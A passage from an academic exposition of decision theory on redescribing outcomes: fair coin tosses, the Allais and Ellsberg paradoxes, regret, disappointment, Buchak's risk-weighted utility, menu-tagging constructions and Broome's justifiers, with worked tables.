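|---|---|---|---|
| gives her the treat | 1/2 | 1/2 | 12 |
| tosses again and keeps to the second result | 1/4 | 3/4 | 11.5 |
| gives it to Ben anyway | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Tossing again would favour Ben, because he would need to win only one of the two tosses, while Anna would need to win both. Once the outcomes record how each child came to get or miss the treat, the mother has a good reason to keep to the result and needs no special strength of will to do so. She could avoid favouring Ben by resolving to toss a second time whoever won the first toss, but she would gain nothing, because the chances would be even, as they were with one toss. Bradley and Stefánsson also mention the explanation that the treat is Anna's once she has won, so Ben no longer has a claim to it. They think this is compatible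 with their own explanation.

They also consider a case in which keeping to the result of a draw involves a loss. An official can give a good to one person, R, or toss a coin between two others, B and G, with the winner suffering a small loss. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances more evenly. Once the coin has landed for B, however, there are no chances left to spread, and giving the good to R would avoid the loss. An official who considered only what was still to come would abandon the draw, and one who foresaw this might as well give the good to R at the start.

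Bradley and Stefánsson think this is too pessimistic, since people use coins to settle such matters all the time. In their view, having a chance is a benefit in itself, even to the person who loses, and the official would destroy this benefit if she ignored the result. She can do so even after the toss, because if she was always going to overrule the coin, B and G never had a real chance, whatever she told them.

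This concern for chances can make it reasonable to avoid information. A mother who wants a fair toss must decide which child has heads before she sees how the coin has landed. If she looks first and then assigns heads, she is picking the child herself. The information would prevent her from holding a fair toss, so she has a reason to avoid it, even though critics sometimes treat a reluctance to learn something for free as a sign of irrationality.

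Experiments with raffle tickets suggest that many people would, in effect, toss again. One household already holds half of the tickets in a raffle for a single prize, and participants divide the other ten, which are blue, between that household and a second one. Most give all ten to the second household, which makes the chances equal. They then learn that the winning ticket is blue and may divide the blue tickets again. Most now split them equally. Together, the two decisions give the first household a 3/4 chance of the prize and the second only 1/4, the same imbalance as in the middle row of the table. Perhaps the participants judge fairness by the chances that remain, or do not notice the combined effect of their decisions. Either way, they are not pursuing an outcome such as "receives it after a draw that was fair from the start". The mother's reasoning is a good justification for keeping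 to a result, but we cannot assume that everyone who likes fair draws reasons as she does.

### Hammond's consequentialism and Machina's reply

The economist Peter Hammond used decision trees to defend expected utility. A decision tree sets out choices and chance events in the order they occur. Hammond's consequentialism, which is distinct from the moral theory of the same name, holds that behaviour in a tree should depend only on the consequences available. An agent partway through a tree should choose as she would if the rest were the whole tree. If two trees make the same consequences available, her choices should lead to the same consequences in both, however the trees arrange choice and chance. Hammond proved that anyone who behaves this way in every tree has preferences that satisfy independence and a form of the sure-thing principle. If her preferences are also continuous, she maximises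 expected utility.

Applied to the mother, the argument takes three steps.

1. When she simply has to choose between the children, she finds either choice acceptable.
2. Now let a coin land first and the mother choose afterwards. Whether it shows heads or tails, she faces the same simple choice, so either child is still acceptable. She may give the treat to Anna in both cases, which amounts to giving it to Anna for certain. She may also give it to Anna on heads and Ben on tails, which amounts to a fair draw.
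3. If she has to choose before the coin lands, the same consequences are available, so giving the treat to Anna must still be acceptable. An option is acceptable only if nothing else on offer is strictly better. The mother therefore cannot strictly prefer the fair draw.

Machina rejects the second step. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* explains this position through Machina's view of past risk. A risk that the agent has already run is gone because she has "consumed" it, like a meal, and a past meal can affect what a person wants next. So at a later point in the tree, the agent should still compare complete prospects, including the branches that did not come about. After the coin has landed for Anna, the mother compares "Anna on heads, Ben on tails" with "another toss on heads, Ben on tails", as in the table of plans, and prefers the first.

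Lotito distinguishes this agent from two others who also violate independence. The first treats the rest of the tree as a new problem and abandons her plans. The second, a sophisticated chooser, also looks only ahead, but she predicts her later choices and rules out any plan she would not carry out. Lotito considers Machina's approach substantially equivalent to the philosopher Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, in which an agent sticks to her original plan even when she would now prefer to do something else. The mother's case is easier, at least on Bradley and Stefánsson's account, because she still thinks it best to give Anna the treat.

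Machina and someone who redescribes the outcomes would give the mother the same advice, but they disagree about whether she violates expected utility. Machina leaves the outcomes as plain allocations and makes the mother's preferences depend on the history, so she violates both independence and Hammond's consequentialism, but reasonably. If the outcomes include the history, the second step of the argument fails for a different reason. After a toss, she chooses between "Anna receives it, having won the draw" and "Ben receives it, though Anna won the draw", and neither was available in the simple choice. Her behaviour can then satisfy Hammond's conditions. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that it does so formally, but suspect that it violates the philosophical idea behind them, that the past should not matter. The proof is sound on either view, but it constrains her preferences only if we first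 decide that the toss is not part of what happens to the children.

### Regret and the Allais paradox

Defenders of the sure-thing principle similarly add feelings about risk to the description of outcomes. The Allais paradox is a good test of this approach because economists have developed detailed theories of these feelings. Baccelli and Mongin use Allais's original prizes, in millions of old French francs. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered balls.

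| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Q1 | 500 | 0 with regret | 100 |
| P2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Q2 | 500 | 0 without regret | 0 |

As in the ticket version, people commonly choose P1 over Q1 and Q2 over P2. The labels on ball 11 are there to stop the sure-thing principle from requiring anyone who prefers P1 to Q1 to also prefer P2 to Q2.

Baccelli and Mongin object that the labels are incomplete. Someone who took P1 and drew ball 5 received 100 when she could have had 500, so she also has something to regret. A proper theory must specify the regret in every cell and how the agent weighs it. They first try the minimax-regret criterion, under which the agent picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Her regret for each ball is the best utility she could have had with that ball minus the utility she got. If 0, 100 and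 500 million have utilities of 0, 70 and 100, the regrets are as follows.

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Q1 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| P2 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Q2 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

The two halves of the table are identical, so the agent prefers P1 to Q1 and also P2 to Q2. She satisfies the sure-thing principle but does not make the Allais choices. More elaborate criteria, which weigh regrets by their probabilities, give the same result, because they too compare the options ball by ball. Someone who holds Q2 and sees ball 11 knows that P2 would have paid 100 million. She has as much to regret as someone who holds Q1 and sees the same ball, so the label "without regret" was a mistake.

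Baccelli and Mongin note one exception, the regret theory that Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982. It recovers the Allais choices by assuming that the two options in a pair depend on separate draws. Someone who wins nothing with Q1 knows that P1 would have paid 100 million, since P1 always does. But someone who wins nothing with Q2 knows only that P2 would have had an 11% chance of paying, so she has much less to regret. This matches the intuition behind the labels, but the theory gives up the sure-thing principle.

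### Disappointment

A person feels regret when another option would have done better with the same ball, and disappointment when her own option would have done better with a different ball. Baccelli and Mongin use a simplified version of David Bell's model of disappointment, in which the value of a prize x is u(x) − d(E − x), where E is the option's average payout and d measures how much it hurts to fall short of that average. Q1 pays 139 million on average and Q2 pays 50 million, so winning nothing is more disappointing with Q1 than with Q2.

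They conclude that a very cautious agent, who looks only at the worst cell of each option, will make both Allais choices. This appears to be a slip. The worst cell of P2 is u(0) − d(11) and that of Q2 is u(0) − d(50). Since d increases with the shortfall, such an agent would take P2 over Q2. The model produces the Allais choices if the agent instead weighs the cells by their probabilities. With the same utilities of 0, 70 and 100, and with d equal to half the square root of the shortfall in millions, P1 comes to 70 and Q1 to about 69.5, while P2 comes to about 6.2 and Q2 to about 6.8.

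When outcomes are sums of money, these preferences violate the sure-thing principle. Replacing 100 with 0 in the last column lowers the average payment of Q1 from 139 to 50 million, which changes how bad it is to win nothing with ball 11. Baccelli and Mongin therefore see a dilemma, since the regret criteria they test satisfy the principle but do not account for the choices, while disappointment explains the choices only by violating the principle. They judge this result to be worse than the one in Sen's examples, where property alpha still held, though only vacuously.

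The dilemma is less damaging than it looks. In the calculation above, the agent weights the value of each cell by its probability and adds up the results. If an outcome is a prize together with the shortfall from the average, she is maximising expected utility and does not violate the sure-thing principle. She violates it only if the outcomes are sums of money, which is the assumption that redescription was meant to replace. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, objects to treating money or material goods as the default description of outcomes. People also care about safety, fairness and regret, and Schwarz thinks that an outcome should specify everything that matters to the agent.

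Baccelli and Mongin are still right to insist on a worked-out theory. Calculating the regret showed that the labels "with regret" and "without regret" do not explain the Allais choices, though they had seemed to. Disappointment explains the choices better, but each outcome must then include the average payment of its lottery, just as the mother's outcomes had to include the odds of the coin.

### Does past risk matter in the same way?

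Howard Raiffa, a pioneer of decision analysis, turned the Allais problem into a sequence of events, which Lotito retells. An agent will draw a ball from an urn that holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If she draws an orange ball, she receives a prize, Q. If she draws a white ball, she chooses between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of five million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. At 8:55 she announces what she will choose if the ball is white. At 9:00 she draws a white ball, and at 9:05 she makes her choice. Raiffa asks whether her choice at 9:05 should depend on what Q would have been, and whether the choice she announces at 8:55 should differ from the one she makes at 9:05.

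If both answers are no, she cannot make the Allais choices. When Q is a million dollars, her announcement amounts to a choice between versions of P1 and Q1, and when Q is nothing, between versions of P2 and Q2. Someone with the usual preferences would announce the certain million in the first case and the gamble in the second. But at 9:05 she faces the same two options in both cases, and the orange balls no longer affect what she can win.

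Machina's agent carries out both announcements, because she still counts the risk she ran at 9:00. Bradley and Stefánsson defend the mother's attention to the past but not this agent's. If she minds risk or future regret, she can eliminate both at 9:05 by taking the certain million, whatever Q would have been. If she gambled and lost, she would feel the same regret in both cases. They therefore think she should take the certain million both times, and plan to do so from the start.

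She may still prefer the gamble when she has to commit before the draw and Q is nothing, because at that stage no option guarantees her a prize. This means giving up what they call Reduction, the assumption that a plan for choosing after the draw is exactly as good as committing beforehand to the same prizes with the same balls. On their account, it matters to her when she learns which colour was drawn. The mother has a reason to look back that this agent lacks, because disregarding the first toss would take away the equal chance she gave Anna, while disregarding the orange balls deprives nobody of anything.

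## Why unlimited redescription makes the theory empty

In the examples so far, the finer descriptions recorded something a reasonable person might care about, such as manners, fairness or regret. But if an outcome's description may include anything, every pattern of choice maximises some utility function, even a pattern with no reason behind it. Two short constructions prove this, one for choices under certainty and one for lotteries.

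### Tagging each option with its menu

Suppose a canteen serves soup, salad and pasta, and a customer chooses her lunch by rolling a die. She picks soup from {soup, salad}, salad from {salad, pasta}, pasta from {soup, pasta}, and soup when all three are available. Her choices from the pairs form a cycle. She also violates property alpha, because she takes soup from the full menu but not from {soup, pasta}.

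We can now replace each option x with the pair (x, S), where S is the menu on which it appears. Soup becomes three different options, one for each menu that includes it. Let u(x, S) be 1 if she chooses x from S and 0 if she does not.

| Menu | Soup | Salad | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| {soup, salad} | 1 | 0 | – |
| {salad, pasta} | – | 1 | 0 |
| {soup, pasta} | 0 | – | 1 |
| {soup, salad, pasta} | 1 | 0 | 0 |

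She always picks the option with the highest utility, so she maximises u. The same argument works for any choice function C, as long as the agent chooses something from every menu S. The highest utility on S is then 1, and the options with that utility are exactly those in C(S).

If each option is tagged with the menu it comes from, two different menus never share an option. Property alpha compares a menu with a smaller one inside it, and no tagged menu contains another, so the property never applies. An agent's choices can't form a cycle either, because in a cycle the same option appears in two comparisons.

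With three dishes there are four menus of at least two dishes, and 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways to pick one dish from each menu. If the customer is never indifferent, only six of these patterns fit a ranking of the three dishes, one for each possible ranking. The theory therefore excludes 18 of the 24 patterns before tagging and none afterwards. Menu tags would also remove the cycle in the holiday preferences of Maurice, a character invented by Broome, whatever his reasons for them. A parallel construction fits a utility function to any behaviour of an AI system, if the system's utility may depend on its whole history.

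### Tagging each prize with its lottery

For choices under risk, start with any valuation V that gives each lottery a number. V need not have anything to do with expected utility. Tag every prize x with the lottery p that it comes from, and set u(x, p) = V(p) for all the prizes in p. Then

EU(p) = Σ p(x) u(x, p) = Σ p(x) V(p) = V(p),

because the probabilities p(x) add up to 1.

Suppose someone likes money but values a 10% chance of ten dollars at 6 and a 90% chance of ten dollars at 1. No utility function for money alone could produce these values, because if she prefers ten dollars to nothing, the 90% chance must have the higher expected utility. But if we tag each outcome with the ticket she held, we can assign a utility of 6 to both winning and losing with the 10% ticket, and 1 to both with the 90% ticket. The expected utilities are then 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6 and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1,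 which match her values.

If her indifference to winning seems suspicious, we can easily remove it by adding the prize in dollars to each utility and subtracting the ticket's average payment, which is $1 for the 10% ticket and $9 for the 90% ticket.

| Ticket | Utility of winning | Utility of losing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 6 + 10 − 1 = 15 | 6 + 0 − 1 = 5 | 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5 = 6 |
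| 90% chance | 1 + 10 − 9 = 2 | 1 + 0 − 9 = −8 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−8) = 1 |

With either ticket, winning is now worth 10 more than losing, and she still prefers the worse odds. The repair always works because the extra terms average to zero.

Independence does not restrict her, because it applies to mixtures that share a third lottery, and no two of the tagged lotteries on offer share an outcome. Ranking lotteries by V still rules out cycles among them, but adding the menu to the tag would remove that restriction too.

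The proof needs a tag that identifies the whole lottery, and a less informative tag may not save the axiom. Baccelli and Mongin show this with a paradox that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds one red ball and two others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Ellsberg would rather bet 100 dollars on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets differs from the first only because both bets also pay out on yellow, so these preferences violate the sure-thing principle. Tagging each payment with the chance of drawing the colour that was drawn, given the urn's actual contents, adds relevant information, since nobody knows the chance of drawing black. But the violation remains, because when the ball is yellow, the two bets in each pair still have the same tagged outcome.

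### Three kinds of emptiness

Calling a theory of choice empty can mean that it rules out no observable choice, that it gives no advice, or that its axioms hold only vacuously. The two constructions are empty in all three senses, but a theory can be empty in only one.

For example, suppose we leave the canteen's dishes untagged and say that the customer is indifferent between all of them. Transitivity and property alpha now apply to her, and she satisfies both whatever she picks. So even the ordinary theory forbids particular picks only if we assume that some of them express a strict preference. Conversely, Sen's polite cake-eater satisfied the restated property alpha vacuously in the two choices Sen described, but the axiom still restricted what she could take when there were four pieces.

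Whether an agent can use the theory to make a decision depends on what she already knows about her own values. The canteen customer cannot use the table of utilities to choose her lunch, because she can't fill it in until she has chosen. A gambler with the valuation V has the same problem, since she must value a ticket as a whole before she can assign utilities to its prizes. But the doctor with two sick children can work out when to toss a coin once she knows how much a fair draw is worth to her. The theory can therefore help her decide, even though an observer who knew nothing about her values, and put no limits on them, could not fault any choice she made.

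Savage's use of the axioms to check his own decisions is harder to preserve under unlimited redescription. If he could resolve every conflict with the axioms by splitting an outcome, he would never have to change a decision.

Baccelli and Mongin trace the regret reply to the Allais paradox back to Raiffa, who set it out in 1968 without endorsing it. Raiffa complained that its flexibility had a drawback, because "no longer is zero the same as zero". This is a complaint about vacuity, since the sure-thing principle does not apply once the zeros differ. Baccelli and Mongin write that earlier critics of redescription do not seem to have considered this logical kind of triviality, but Raiffa's remark comes close to it.

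Tversky's warning in 1975 was broader. He thought unconstrained redescription would empty the theory "from both descriptive and normative standpoints". Nothing a psychologist observed could then conflict with the theory, and it would give no guidance to a person making a decision.

In 1979, Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson discussed P4, another of Savage's axioms, which requires that the event someone prefers to bet on should not depend on the size of the prize. Someone who would rather win 100 dollars on rain than on a coin landing heads should also prefer rain when the prize is 1,000 dollars. MacCrimmon and Larsson pointed out that if we redefined the consequences whenever someone appeared to violate P4, the axiom would be a tautology and forbid nothing. They allowed some redefinition, but asked for a balance "between redefining consequences to avoid a violation and letting a violation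 stand". Sen similarly warned in 1997 that menu tags leave the axioms with nothing to rule out, and the count of 24 canteen patterns confirms this.

### Buchak and Pettigrew on risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak also thinks that unlimited redescription makes expected utility theory trivial. Her *Risk and Rationality* (2013) proposes a different theory for people who are cautious in the way the Allais choices suggest. Take a lottery with a worse prize x and a better prize y, where y has probability p. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

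REU = u(x) + r(p) [u(y) − u(x)].

The function r represents the agent's attitude to risk. It never decreases as p rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 1/4. With more than two prizes, the agent starts with the utility of the worst one and adds the gain from each prize to the next better one, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least the better prize.

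We can evaluate the Allais options again with r(p) = p² and the utilities used earlier for regret and disappointment (0 for nothing, 70 for 100 million francs and 100 for 500 million). Q1, for example, comes to 0.99² × 70 + 0.10² × 30, or about 68.91.

| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 70.00 | 70.00 | 0 |
| Q1 | 72.30 | 68.91 | 3.39 |
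| P2 | 7.70 | 0.85 | 6.85 |
| Q2 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 9.00 |

An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities would take Q1 and Q2. Buchak's agent takes P1 and Q2, as Allais did, even though each sum of money has the same utility for her wherever it appears. Buchak thinks that preferences like these can be reasonable and that describing the outcomes more finely can't properly account for them. The agent cares about how the possible results are spread, which is a property of the lottery as a whole. She can have these preferences without expecting to feel regret or disappointment. Schwarz notes that Buchak argues specifically against "global redescriptions", which build properties of the whole lottery into the outcomes.

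In *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), Richard Pettigrew gives a reason to resist any departure from expected utility theory. If an agent violates the theory, her preferences among acts do not match her own estimates of their value. For example, a coin toss between nothing and a prize worth 100 has an average value of 50, but with r(p) = p², Buchak's agent would give it up for a certain prize worth only 30. Redescription could remove the mismatch without changing her preferences, because the value of each result would then reflect the risk she took to get it. According to Schwarz, Pettigrew restated Buchak's model in this way in a 2015 paper, keeping the expected-utility rule and constraining the utility function instead.

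One simple method is to take each option's difference from the last column of the table and subtract it from the utility of every prize in that option. In Q1, winning 500 million is then worth 96.61, winning 100 million is worth 66.61, and winning nothing is worth −3.39. Their probability-weighted average is 68.91, the risk-weighted value of Q1.

The second construction already guaranteed that some utilities would reproduce the preferences of Buchak's agent, because her formula is just another valuation V. Finding such utilities is therefore no achievement in itself. But the redescribed theory has more content than the construction if it derives the utility of every tagged prize from one utility function for money and one function r. It then rules out the person who preferred a 10% chance of ten dollars to a 90% chance, since r(0.9) is never smaller than r(0.1). It also links gambles for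 different prizes. If an even chance of a gain worth 40 is worth 10 to an agent, an even chance of a gain worth 80 must be worth 20.

With that restriction, Pettigrew's approach rules out the same choices as Buchak's theory, and an agent who knows her own u and r can use it for advice. But the complaint about vacuity still applies. No two of the tagged lotteries on offer share an outcome, so independence does not restrict the choice between them. All the restrictions come from the formula for utility.

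Some finer outcomes can always reproduce the preferences of Buchak's agent, so Buchak can't object that none do. She could more plausibly object that they misdescribe what the agent values. In the calculation above, winning nothing is worth −3.39 after Q1 and −9 after Q2, but someone who feared regret or disappointment would expect to feel worse after Q1. We could get the same totals by instead multiplying each prize's utility by the ratio of its weight in Buchak's formula to its probability. Winning nothing would then be worth 0 in every option, but in Q1 the prize of 500 million would be worth 10 and the prize of 100 million 76.3. It is hard to believe that the agent would rather win the smaller prize, and we can't tell from the agent's choices between the lotteries which set of utilities is correct.

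### Adding assumptions about utility

Schwarz accepts that any behaviour can fit expected utility theory as philosophers understand it, and thinks this is "as it should be". For any behaviour, we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way, and who serves her goal by doing so. Economists want to derive laws of supply and demand, so they assume more, for instance that the utility of goods does not depend on how the buyer acquired them. On this view the theory was always a framework, and anyone who wants predictions from it must add assumptions about utility.

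Newton's second law has a similar role in physics. On its own, F = ma is compatible with any motion, because we can always suppose that some force produced it. Combined with the law of gravitation, it rules out almost every path a planet might take. The canteen customer who was indifferent between all the dishes also supports Schwarz's reply, because her case shows that the axioms need an extra assumption even without redescription.

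Erna's fruit basket shows how such an assumption can restore a prohibition. Suppose that she never wants the orange, that taking nothing is worth 0, and that an apple is normally worth v. If the apple is the last piece of fruit, taking it lowers its value to her by a fixed amount c, which is zero or more, so it is worth v − c. If v = 3 and c = 5, she leaves the apple when it is alone and takes it when there is also an orange. The table shows which combinations of choices each version of the theory allows, ignoring ties.

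| Apple alone | Apple and orange | No tags | Menu tags, no limits | Menu tags, fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| takes apple | takes apple | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| leaves it | leaves it | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| leaves it | takes apple | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| takes apple | leaves it | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |

The fixed cost rules out the last row because taking the apple on its own requires v to be greater than c, and therefore greater than zero, while leaving it when there is an orange requires v to be less than zero. The assumption allows for Erna's manners and still rules out some patterns of choice, but only if we settle it before we see her choices. If she took the apple on its own and we then decided that she must enjoy taking the last piece, every row of the table would be allowed.

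Schwarz would rather constrain the utility function like this than change the expected-utility rule. Mongin and Baccelli (2020) called such constraints "utterly unpractical" for models of regret, and Schwarz concedes that they may be right.

The reply works well when the theory is used for prediction, but less well when it is used as a standard of rationality. If Erna took the lone apple but left it when there was also an orange, her choices would refute our hypothesis about her manners. She might still have a good reason, such as wanting to leave the next guest a choice of fruit. To call her irrational, we would need an assumption about which differences between outcomes may reasonably matter to her, and a guess about what she likes does not provide one.

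## Rules for when two outcomes count as different: justifiers and their rivals

The philosopher John Broome proposed such an assumption in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He argued that only some differences between outcomes can justify a preference, and that rationality requires indifference to the rest. Other philosophers would rather not judge the agent's reasons, and have looked for a test based on what she cares about. Two characters help to compare these approaches. Their preferences have exactly the same form, but only one character seems reasonable.

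### Maurice and the stock picker

Broome's character Maurice is deciding how to spend a holiday. He would rather stay at home than go to Rome, because visiting cities bores him. He would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and do nothing. (Turning them down for Rome strikes him as cultured.) If H is home, R is Rome and M is mountaineering, his preferences form a cycle:

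H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H

We can remove the cycle by splitting one outcome. Let Hᵣ be staying at home after turning down Rome, and Hₘ staying at home after turning down mountaineering. Then

Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ,

and Maurice has an ordinary ranking of four outcomes.

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, does the same for an investor called Herb, whose only aim is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen, or Volkswagen when he could have Renault, but he likes the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Renault. If Fᵣ is buying Fiat after turning down Renault, and Fᵥ is buying Fiat after turning down Volkswagen, his ranking is

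Fᵣ ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fᵥ.

Herb's preferences have the same form as Maurice's and differ only in the names, so a rule based only on form cannot permit one set and forbid the other.

### Justifiers and requirements of indifference

Broome calls a difference between two outcomes a justifier if it makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under his principle of individuation, two outcomes count as different if and only if they differ in a justifier. He also states a rational requirement of indifference, under which we can describe outcomes as finely as we like, but the agent must be indifferent between any two that do not differ in a justifier.

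Broome treats these as essentially the same condition, because a justifier "is simply the opposite of a rational requirement of indifference". To see why, suppose that nothing about turning down the mountains could justify Maurice in preferring one of Hᵣ and Hₘ to the other. Under the principle of individuation, they are a single outcome, H, and his preferences are cyclic. Under the requirement of indifference, they remain two outcomes, but he must be indifferent between them. His ranking and transitivity together imply Hᵣ ≻ Hₘ, which violates that requirement, so his preferences are irrational under both rules. If there is a justifier, both rules permit his preferences.

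Both rules also let the axioms rule out some patterns of choice again. Tagging each canteen dish with its menu made all 24 patterns possible. If the customer must be indifferent to which menu the soup, salad or pasta comes from, the tags make no difference, and only the six patterns that fit a strict ranking of the dishes remain.

According to Broome, a fact can be a justifier if it makes an outcome better or worse. If it really is cowardly to stay at home after turning down the mountains, then Hₘ is worse than Hᵣ and Maurice may prefer Hᵣ. Herb seems to have no such defence, because a Fiat share pays the same return whichever other share he turned down.

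### The argument against moderate Humeanism

David Hume held that a desire is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief. In his example, someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched is not unreasonable. A moderate Humean accepts this about each preference on its own, but thinks preferences can be irrational if they are inconsistent with one another. On this view, the axioms of decision theory define consistency, and rationality requires nothing more of preferences. An extreme Humean thinks rationality allows any pattern of preferences.

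Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable. Mamou reconstructs the argument in seven steps, which run roughly as follows.

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences among H, R and M seem rational but are not transitive.
3. Splitting H into Hᵣ and Hₘ makes them transitive.
4. If an agent may split outcomes however she likes, she can make any preferences transitive, and the axiom forbids nothing.
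5. To prevent this, rationality must either forbid some splits or require indifference between some of the resulting outcomes.
6. A moderate Humean can accept neither rule, because each excludes preferences that are consistent with all the agent's others, such as Herb's preference for Fᵣ over Fᵥ.
7. The moderate Humean must therefore allow every pattern of choice, as the extreme Humean does.

In a 1993 paper, Broome concluded that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

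This conclusion concerns practical preferences, which are preferences between options that someone could choose between. Maurice's preference for Hᵣ over Hₘ is not practical, because he could never choose between staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down mountaineering. A Humean might therefore look for inconsistency among non-practical preferences, as James Dreier does. Mamou instead rejects step 6.

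### Which feelings can be justifiers?

Cowardice is a convenient justifier because most people agree that it is a fault. Filipović changes the story to make the question harder. Maurice now expects that if he stays at home, he will watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to visit any. His preferences are the same as before, and we can split staying at home into two outcomes, "home, feeling silly" and "home, not feeling silly".

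Filipović argues that Broome's principle does not tell us whether to allow this split. We need to know whether feeling silly makes the evening worse, but we can't know that until we have decided whether Maurice can reasonably distinguish the two evenings. If feeling silly is a justifier, Herb's hatred of certain pairings may be one too, and Broome would need a list of permitted feelings. If it is not, Maurice may ask why he should choose an option he values less in order to be rational.

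Broome can answer part of this. Feeling silly in front of the television is an unpleasant part of the evening, like a headache, so it seems reasonable to count it. If owning Fiat shares would make Herb miserable for years because he could have had Volkswagen, his misery would count too, but he would no longer be someone who cares only about returns. Broome rejects a redescription in another case, where comparing an outcome with different alternatives brings different considerations to mind but does not change how good the outcome is. Herb's dislike of an idea may likewise be only a consideration that the comparison brings to mind.

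Maurice's question about why he should care is harder to answer. Broome regards the transitivity of goodness as a matter of logic, so on his view unusual tastes exempt nobody from it. Filipović replies that even if this were true, it is unclear why a logical fact about goodness should govern Maurice's actions as well as his beliefs.

Baccelli and Mongin think "rational" is ambiguous in Broome's principle. In a thin sense, the polite cake-eater is rational if her choices fit together once we assume that she cares about politeness. In a thick sense, her rationality also depends on whether politeness was appropriate at that table, and perhaps on whether politeness is a good institution. They point out that most decision theory uses the thin sense. But the thin sense cannot exclude Herb, because his choices fit together if we assume that he prefers Fᵣ to Fᵥ, and we can always assume that. Broome's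 principle therefore rules something out only in the thick sense, and anyone who applies it needs views about what is worth caring about.

### Claims and fair draws

Broome's theory of fairness supplies those views for fair draws. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that the theory concerns claims. Someone has a claim to a good if others owe it to her in particular, as parents owe their children attention. A claim may come from a need, a right, a debt of gratitude or something else. Fairness requires us to treat equal claims equally, so whether Ben has been treated fairly depends on how Anna has been treated. A description of only what happened to Ben would leave out whether he was treated fairly.

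If Anna and Ben have equal claims to a single treat, the perfectly fair course is to give it to neither. Claims ought to be satisfied too, but Broome treats that as a moral requirement separate from fairness. A fair draw satisfies only one child's claim, so it falls short of perfect fairness. It is still fairer than simply picking one of them, because it gives both children the same chance.

Whether to hold a draw then depends on how much good the treat would do. Suppose perfect fairness is worth 5, the partial fairness of a draw is worth 2, and picking a child without a draw has no fairness value.

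| | Treat worth 10 | Treat worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets it | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Fair draw | 10 + 2 = 12 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| The mother picks a child | 10 + 0 = 10 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

With these numbers, the mother should hold a draw for the treat if it is worth more than 3, and otherwise give it to nobody. Piller describes children who cannot agree on a Sunday outing and would rather stay at home than risk seeing a sibling win a draw. On Broome's theory they have some reason for this preference, though their parents may still think the outing matters more.

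"Anna receives it after a fair draw" and "Anna receives it because her mother picked her" differ in how fairly Ben was treated. This difference is a justifier, so the mother may prefer to toss a coin without violating independence. But someone who strictly prefers tossing a coin between two identical umbrellas to just taking one cannot appeal to fairness, because umbrellas have no claims. Under the principle, her preference is irrational unless she has another justifier, such as finding it a burden to choose.

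Applying Broome's theory of fairness still takes ethical judgement. Piller asks whether young patients should have priority over old ones for scarce life-saving treatment. If everyone has a claim to a reasonably long life, the young have the stronger claim, and a draw with equal chances would ignore the difference. If sick people have a claim only to medical attention, the claims may be equal and the draw would be fair. Two doctors could therefore accept the theory and still disagree about whether the draw adds anything good to its result.

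### Asking about choices that nobody could offer

In *Rational preference* (1996), Dreier is sympathetic to Humeanism and objects to inventing excuses for an agent. Suppose Maurice has never thought about cowardice and has failed to notice that his preferences form a cycle. Redescribing his options to mention cowardice would make his choices consistent, but it would misrepresent his reasons for them. Dreier would therefore ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to home because he cares about what he would be turning down. If that is not his reason, his preferences are irrational. The philosopher Lara Buchak states the resulting rule as a principle of individuation by actual preferences, on which two outcomes are different if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other.

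Dreier tests this with non-practical preferences. The outcomes Hᵣ, R, M and Hₘ make six pairs, and Maurice can face three of them as choices between two holidays: Hᵣ or R, R or M, and M or Hₘ. He can never choose between Hᵣ and M, because staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering means turning down mountaineering, not Rome. But he can imagine a holiday at home that involves no cowardice and ask himself whether he would prefer it to mountaineering. Transitivity requires that he would, and it also requires R ≻ Hₘ and Hᵣ ≻ Hₘ. If he honestly reports other preferences, he is inconsistent even after the split.

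Not everyone will count the answers as preferences. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, adopts a working definition on which someone prefers A to B if she would choose A given a choice between them. This definition is hard to apply to a choice that could never arise. Dreier's test makes more sense if a preference is a comparative attitude, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it. Savage's theory is some precedent for the test, since it too requires agents to rank acts they could hardly ever perform.

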